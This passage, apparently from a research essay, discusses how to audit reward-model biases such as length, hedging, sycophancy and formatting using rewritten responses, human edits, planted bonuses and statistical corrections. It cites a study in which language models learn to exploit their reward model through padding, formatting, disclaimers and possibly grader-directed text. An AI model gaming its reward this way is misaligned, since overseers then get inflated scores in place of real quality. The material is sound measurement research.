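A defender of rewriting can reply that an auditor does not need a pure effect of length. Reber and colleagues note that some ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable in causal inference, citing Miguel Hernán's article *Does Water Kill?*. They consider it an advantage of rewriting that an auditor can specify in plain language which property to change. "Length" may be vague, but the instruction "repeat each main point once in different words" is fairly precise, and following it has a definite effect on a particular set of responses.

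This reply works for most of the instructions above, because a rewriter can add padding, detail, praise or blanket hedging. But a rewriter can't make a response agree with a false claim and change nothing else, because agreeing also changes the response's correctness. The auditor has to accept this or change the prompt instead.

The reply also limits what the auditor can conclude. An effect of −0.75 for padding is not evidence about the effect of added detail, but readers may treat it as such if it is called "the effect of length". This also affects comparisons between naive and rewrite-based estimates, because long answers in a dataset are long in many ways, not just the ones a particular rewriter chose.

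The choice of instruction should then depend on the purpose of the audit. *BiasReducer* trained the language model Qwen3-4B with the unedited RM-Mistral-7B as its reward, and the model's average response grew from 274 words to 331. Claude's rating of the responses' quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10, while the share of unnecessarily verbose responses rose from 53% to 74%. Much of the added length was evidently padding. To predict this kind of change, an auditor of RM-Mistral-7B would do better to ask for rewrites that add padding than for ones that add relevant detail.

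A precise instruction helps only if the rewriter follows it, and GPT-4o sometimes answered questions it should have rewritten. Reber and colleagues recommend generating some rewrites, reading them, and revising the instruction until they look right. It would be safer to finish these revisions before scoring any text, because an auditor who tried several instructions for an attribute as flexible as hedging, and looked at the rewards each time, could probably find one to support either conclusion.

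## What can replace human-edited pairs in a reward model audit?

Even after the instruction is settled, an auditor needs evidence that the rewrites are sound and that the estimate is right. Published work provides less of this evidence than its checks suggest. Some checks examine the rewritten texts, but others show only whether people share the reward model's preference.

### Asking people which version they prefer

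Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people compare the two versions in each pair. For lists, jargon, length and sycophancy, they recruited participants in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant read a question and both responses, chose one or declared a tie, and briefly explained the choice. The vagueness pairs were about research on language technology, so the researchers judged those themselves.

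| Attribute | How often reward models chose the version with more of it | How often people did | Pairs with a human majority | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About as often | 95 | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 89 | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 91 | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 85 | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 98 | 85.7% |

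The 47.5% rate for jargon is more than twice the rate at which people chose jargon, though it would look neutral without the human figures.

The last column counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing between the responses at random would average 75%, or about 71% if they also declared a tie a third of the time. The judges agreed no more than this on length and sycophancy. The majority chose the shorter version in about two thirds of the length pairs, but its choice on any one pair was not very reliable. Part of the 40.6% disagreement between reward models and people on sycophancy must therefore be noise in the human votes.

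The study tests whether people share the reward models' preferences, but it doesn't test the rewrites, because the judges saw the same off-target changes as the models. In the published vagueness example, the specific version is continuous prose, and the vague one is a list of topics with headings such as "Data Utilization". Most of the human judges preferred the prose, and the preference model preferred the list. Since reward models chose lists in 89.5% of the formatting pairs, the formatting could explain the model's choice as well as the vagueness could. More human votes on the same pair wouldn't show which explanation is right.

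Checking the texts could also have shown whether GPT-4o received the wrong instruction for turning lists back into prose. The instruction printed in the paper's appendix is a copy of the one for sycophancy, which asks the rewriter to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a printing error, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, many of the supposedly plain versions may still have been lists. Counting the lists on each side would show this.

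Such a study could also test the rewrites with little extra work. Participants could say which version is longer or more technical, then name any other difference that affected their choice. Their written explanations may already include some of this information. If many people preferred the shorter version in a pair meant to differ only in length because it was "more specific", the rewriter changed more than the length.

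### Filtering pairs with a reward model

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a method called Crome to train reward models on rewrites. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that matter to an answer's quality, such as accuracy and completeness, then writes versions of the answer that are better or worse on one of them. The method starts from about 60,000 pairs of responses and generates roughly eleven times as many new pairs, of which filtering removes around three quarters.

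Crome's main filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the original pairs. It keeps a new pair only if the baseline gives the supposedly better version less than a 0.8 probability of winning, meaning that the baseline is wrong or not very confident. This makes sense for training, because a reward model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly. But the filter doesn't check whether the rewrite worked, and it can even raise the share of failed rewrites among the pairs it keeps.

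Suppose that 900 of 1,000 rewrites improve the answer and 100 accidentally make it worse. The baseline confidently ranks the rewrite higher in 80% of the successful pairs and 20% of the failed ones. The filter removes those pairs and keeps 180 successful pairs and 80 failed ones, so the share of failures rises from 10% to 31%. If an auditor selected pairs by their scores, the selection itself would also change the average effect.

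Crome also uses automated checks, such as fluency scoring. These do examine the rewrite, but a fluent text may still contain off-target changes. According to Crome, some superficial features are likely to change along with the intended attribute, as length may change with clarity. To counter this, Crome pairs both answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally.

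An auditor could borrow this idea by scoring a pair with an unrelated prompt. Any difference that remains must come from something other than how well the two texts answer the question. If a hedged version scores 0.5 points higher with its own prompt and 0.4 higher with an unrelated one, most of the effect probably has little to do with whether the caution was appropriate. The result would only be suggestive, though, because a reward model may behave unpredictably on off-topic answers.

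The paper also repeats the training with a weaker rewriter, Gemma-3-27B. The resulting reward model ranked 85.2% of the pairs in RewardBench correctly, compared with 87.8% when Gemini wrote the training pairs and about 81% without any added pairs. This is good evidence that training on the rewrites helps and that the benefit doesn't depend on one rewriter. It doesn't show that either rewriter changed only one attribute, because imperfect pairs can also be useful for training.

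### Editing by rule

A computer program can sometimes make the edits instead. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how small language models learn to exploit the reward model used to train them. Their measure of true quality, the "gold reward", was the average score from two stronger reward models. A response's "rent" is its score from the training reward model minus its gold reward, with both on a common scale.

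To find out which behaviours produced this rent, they wrote eight rules that each delete one behaviour and leave the rest of the text unchanged. The rules cover formatting, repeated sentences, concluding summaries, disclaimers, lists of resources, template phrases, restatements of the prompt and self-evaluation. A behaviour's effect is the drop in rent when it is deleted. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent gained in training when a Qwen language model learned from a Qwen-based reward model, but at most 4% with a Llama-based reward model.

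Wang and colleagues checked the rules on a collection of 46,500 responses.

| Rule | Share of responses changed | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 66.6% | No content removed |
| Concluding summaries | 23.5% | No answer line lost in 10,907 rewrites |
| Repeated sentences | 7.4% | No false positives |
| Lists of resources | 5.8% | No false positives |
| Disclaimers | 4.7% | 87% of removed sentences were disclaimers |
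| Restatements of the prompt | 1.5% | 3 of 20 cases borderline |

Spot checks test the rewrites directly, and they affected the results. After checking 110 rewrites, the researchers tightened several rules. They had also written a rule to detect text addressed to a grader, but all 20 matches they examined were legitimate content. Without that check, they might have reported a behaviour that never occurred. They made these changes before measuring how much each behaviour affected the reward, so those measurements couldn't influence the rules.

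None of the 10,907 summary rewrites lost the line containing the final answer. That count has no sampling error because it covers every summary rewrite, but it measures only one kind of damage. A response could keep its answer and still end abruptly.

The 87% precision for disclaimers leaves more room for error. Suppose a reward model doesn't respond to disclaimers but adds 0.5 points to the reward for each ordinary sentence. Since 13% of the deleted sentences are ordinary, each deletion lowers the reward by 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 points on average, and disclaimers appear to raise it by that amount. Wang and colleagues don't report recall, the share of all disclaimers that the rule finds. If it finds only half of them, the effect of removing every disclaimer from a response could be about twice the estimate.

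Subtracting the gold reward gives some protection against such errors. If a deletion makes the text less coherent and both scores fall by 0.2, their difference, the rent, doesn't change. An ordinary audit has no second score to subtract. Even with a gold reward, the protection fails if the two scores respond differently to the damage, and the measured effect is then on rent, not on the reward.

Rules can add text as well as delete it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* reconstructs the reWordBench benchmark from its published description. The benchmark's edits include putting quotation marks around a response, inserting spaces around punctuation and appending a random web address. Another edit repeats an empty phrase such as "and true is true". This makes an answer longer without adding information, so nobody needs to check it for new facts. But a reward model may penalise the phrase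 because it is strange, and that would be little evidence of how the model scores ordinary padding.

Few of the attributes in an audit are as easy to edit by rule. To study sycophancy, Wang and colleagues asked 300 factual questions in several forms, including one in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and compared responses that accepted the suggestion with responses that didn't. The comparison can be confounded because these responses are not counterfactual pairs.

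Their rules barely changed response length either, so they estimated length's contribution from natural differences between responses to the same prompt. On synthetic data with a planted slope of 0.5, this method returned 0.51. This checks the method against a known answer, but the method involves no rewriting. The language-model ratings by He and colleagues measure the quality of rewrites, not the accuracy of an estimated effect. None of these checks compares a rewrite-based estimate of an effect on a reward model with a known effect.

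### Do human-edited responses already exist?

*HelpSteer3* (2025) is a public dataset of feedback and edits by more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. One group wrote feedback on how helpful a response was, and a separate group edited the response to follow the feedback. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and several languages, and some are multi-turn conversations. These texts are much closer than restaurant reviews to what an auditor of a reward model studies.

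However, the *HelpSteer3* editors had to improve a response rather than change a single aspect of it, as in CEBaB. An editor following feedback on helpfulness may correct a fact, add a step and shorten the introduction at once. The change in reward would then be the combined effect of all three edits.

Some of the feedback may be about only one fault. For programming answers, the annotators were encouraged to consider whether the code had enough comments. If the feedback on an answer is limited to missing comments, the human edit should come close to changing only that attribute. An auditor could search the dataset for such cases, then read the edits to check that they change nothing else.

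These cases would not be a random sample, because they include only responses that someone thought had the fault. They would also mostly run in one direction, since people complain that an answer is too long or too vague but rarely ask for more flattery. The edits might therefore help check rewrites that remove padding, but not rewrites that make a response more sycophantic.

Human edits that change several things are still useful, because an auditor can give the rewriter the same feedback the human editor received and compare the changes in reward. If human edits raise the score by 0.6 points on average and the rewriter's edits raise it by 1.1, the rewriter is doing something that people don't do in response to the same feedback. This would test the rewriter on realistic responses, but not on the instruction the audit uses.

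The dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), which supplied the responses for Reber and colleagues' test of helpfulness, contains ratings instead of edits. About 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses attribute by attribute. They received written definitions and examples for every rating level and took a test on 35 responses at the end of their training. An auditor could check rewrites in a similar way, by having raters score the original and the rewrite on several attributes without knowing which is which. The score for the target attribute should change, and the other scores should stay about the same.

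### Adding a known bonus to the reward

An auditor who has no edited pairs can still create a known effect by changing the reward. Let k(y) be the number of times a feature occurs in a response, and let b be a bonus for each occurrence:

new reward = R(x, y) + b × k(y)

For each pair, the bonus changes the difference in reward by b times the difference in the count. The estimated effect therefore shifts by

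b × (average count with the attribute − average count without it)

If the feature is the target attribute, the bonus serves as a positive control. If the rewriter was told to leave the feature alone, the correct shift is zero, and any other result measures leakage, which is how much the feature changes along with the target.

In this invented audit of hedging, the hedged and unhedged texts are both rewrites, and each row uses a separate 1-point bonus.

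| What earns the bonus | Average count, hedged | Average count, unhedged | Shift in the estimate | Correct shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one phrase from a list of hedges | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Each 100 words | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0 |
| At least one heading | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |

The audit recovers 88% of the bonus for hedging. Either the rewriter sometimes failed to add or remove a hedge, or the list misses some of the hedges the rewriter used. The hedged texts are also 24 words longer on average, though headings hardly changed. A caveat needs a few words, so the auditor should decide beforehand how much extra length counts as part of hedging.

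The shift depends only on the counts, so the auditor doesn't need to rewrite or rescore anything and could get the same numbers by counting the features. But the bonus goes through the entire calculation, so it can also expose a reversed sign, a mislabelled group or a wrong weight. The bonus is even more informative when an audit reports something other than an average, such as the share of pairs in which one version wins, because its effect on that share also depends on the original scores.

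This test can detect changes that depend on the direction of the rewrite, which the vowel test of double rewriting would probably miss. In the earlier example of length and formatting, 90% of the lengthened texts had formatting but only 30% of the shortened ones did. A 1-point bonus for formatting would shift the estimated effect of length by 0.6 points, although the correct shift is zero.

Leakage of 0.6 isn't an error of 0.6 in the real audit. The error also depends on how much the reward model values formatting, which the auditor doesn't know. A second audit can supply this if its rewrites change the same two features in different proportions. Suppose the rewrites for formatting change formatting by one unit and length by 0.2. The two audits estimate effects of 0.2 for length and 1.8 for formatting. If L and F are the true effects, then

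L + 0.6F = 0.2

0.2L + F = 1.8

The solution, L = −1 and F = 2, matches the values in the invented reward model. This calculation works only if no other relevant feature changed and the effects add up without interacting. It also becomes unstable if both instructions change the features in nearly the same proportions.

A bonus can also test for interactions. Suppose a bonus b rewards hedging only in responses that have headings. If 10% of the originals have headings, adding hedges to all of them should raise the average reward by 0.1b. If 70% of the rewrites have headings, double rewriting will estimate about 0.7b. Because the auditor knows the correct value, they can measure the error caused by the earlier problem of an effect that differs between original and rewritten text.

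A planted bonus still covers only features that someone thought of and can count. A rewriter might make every hedged answer warmer or slightly less accurate, and a word count would not show it. The test also does little to check whether the hedges make sense, since an answer that says cattle possibly cannot fly would get the full bonus.

Training the preference into a reward model would be more realistic, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did something close to this. They trained reward models on up to 1,000 added pairs per attribute in which the rejected response had been made longer, vaguer or otherwise more biased. The share of pairs in which the models chose the longer version then fell by 15.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 29.7). So the audit detected a change in the expected direction, but the correct size of the change was not known.

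But GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to penalise its way of lengthening a text rather than length in general. Using a second rewriter for the test pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

### Correcting the estimate with a human-edited subsample

People can't edit thousands of long responses cheaply, but they can edit enough to measure the rewriter's average error. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 responses with rewrites by a language model. For another 150 responses, drawn at random from the same collection, both the rewriter and a person make the same change. Let M be the effect computed from the language model's version and H the effect computed from the person's version. The corrected estimate is

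average of M over the 2,000 + average of (H − M) over the 150

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. If the rewrites give an average effect of 0.40 points, and the human edits give an effect 0.18 points smaller on the 150 responses that have both, the corrected effect is 0.22 points.

The uncertainty has two sources, which add up because the two groups of responses are separate. If M has a standard deviation of 1.0 and H − M has one of 0.6, the standard error is

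√(1.0²/2,000 + 0.6²/150) = √(0.0005 + 0.0024) ≈ 0.054

The example's 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.33, which excludes the uncorrected estimate of 0.40. The table compares this design with some alternatives, assuming that H also has a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Language-model pairs | Human-edited responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.022, plus an unknown bias |
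| 0 | 150 | 0.082 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 0.054 |
| 4,000 | 150 | 0.051 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.041 |

The combined design is as precise as using about 345 human edits alone. Doubling the number of rewrites hardly improves precision, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. Doubling the number of human edits helps much more.

The gain depends on how closely the two kinds of edit agree on individual responses. A standard deviation of 0.6 for the difference implies a correlation of 0.82 between M and H. If the standard deviation were above about 0.96, the 150 human edits alone would give a more precise answer. So the language model's pairs are worth using only if their errors are fairly consistent, but those errors can be large.

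The auditor should apply the correction even when the average difference isn't statistically significant. The standard error of that average is 0.049 here, so a significance test would usually fail to detect a bias of 0.05 points, and skipping the correction would leave that bias in the result.

Measuring small effects takes far more human editing. To support a claim that length bias is close to zero, an auditor might want a standard error of 0.02 points. With the same standard deviations, that would take 10,000 rewrites and 1,200 human edits. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their participants about $15 an hour. At that rate, if an edit takes 20 minutes, 150 edits cost $750 and 1,200 cost $6,000. Skilled editors would cost more, and any checking would add to the total.

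The auditor can reuse the edited texts for any number of reward models but has to recalculate the correction for each, because the rewriter's error also depends on the reward model. The auditor should also correct the effects of adding and removing the attribute separately, since rewriters tend to handle the two differently. With 75 human edits in each direction, the standard error of each average difference is about 0.07.

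The human editors need the same instruction as the rewriter and should see neither its version nor any scores. They must work without a chatbot, or their edits will contain the same habits the correction is supposed to measure. If they skip the hardest responses, the correction will apply only to the easier ones. Having two people edit some of the same responses would show how much the result depends on the editor.

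The correction moves the estimate towards the effect of human edits, even if those edits change more than the intended attribute. It can't remove an error that people and language models share, and agreement with human edits may still reflect a common style of editing. People can also fix a clumsy phrase while changing the attribute, so someone else should compare the two texts and mark every difference. When an attribute can't be changed on its own, a person has no advantage over a language model.

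The correction applies only to the overall average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that average while separate estimates for, say, medical and cooking answers are still wrong.

### Changing the rewriter and the instruction

If human edits are impossible or too expensive, an auditor can still get a lower limit on the error by using a second rewriter. Suppose one language model's rewrites give an effect of 0.40 points and another's give 0.12 for the same responses and instruction. The estimates differ by 0.28, so apart from sampling error, at least one is off by 0.14 or more, which an auditor using only the first rewriter would not have seen.

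Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two language models trained on similar text may share a flaw. If both add headings when they lengthen an answer, for example, their estimates will match for that reason. Choosing rewriters from different developers helps, but a fixed rule is more likely to have different flaws. For disclaimers, an auditor could compare the language models' removals with deletions like those of Wang and colleagues, which may leave an awkward gap but won't polish the rest of the answer.

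A comparison of two rewriters has to use their uncorrected estimates. Correcting the estimates with human-edited responses removes each rewriter's average error relative to the human edits, so the two averages should match even if one rewriter is poor. If the corrected estimates still differ by more than chance would explain, the human-edited responses are probably not representative of the rest.

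An auditor can change the rewrite instruction to test whether the estimated effect depends on wording, or to measure a different attribute. Replacing "add a caveat" with "include a caveat" should leave the estimate almost the same. If it moves from 0.40 to 0.20, it depends on wording that no reader of the audit would consider important. Switching from blanket hedging to justified hedging changes the attribute, so the auditor would need new human edits, because those made under the first definition measure something else.

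With two rewriters, two definitions and a paraphrase of each definition, the auditor has eight estimates to choose from. Wang and colleagues fixed their analysis plans before the experiments and logged each later change and the data they had seen by then. A reward model audit could do the same and report all eight estimates. If the effect is positive in every version but ranges from 0.05 to 0.45 points, its sign is reasonably robust to these choices but its size is not.
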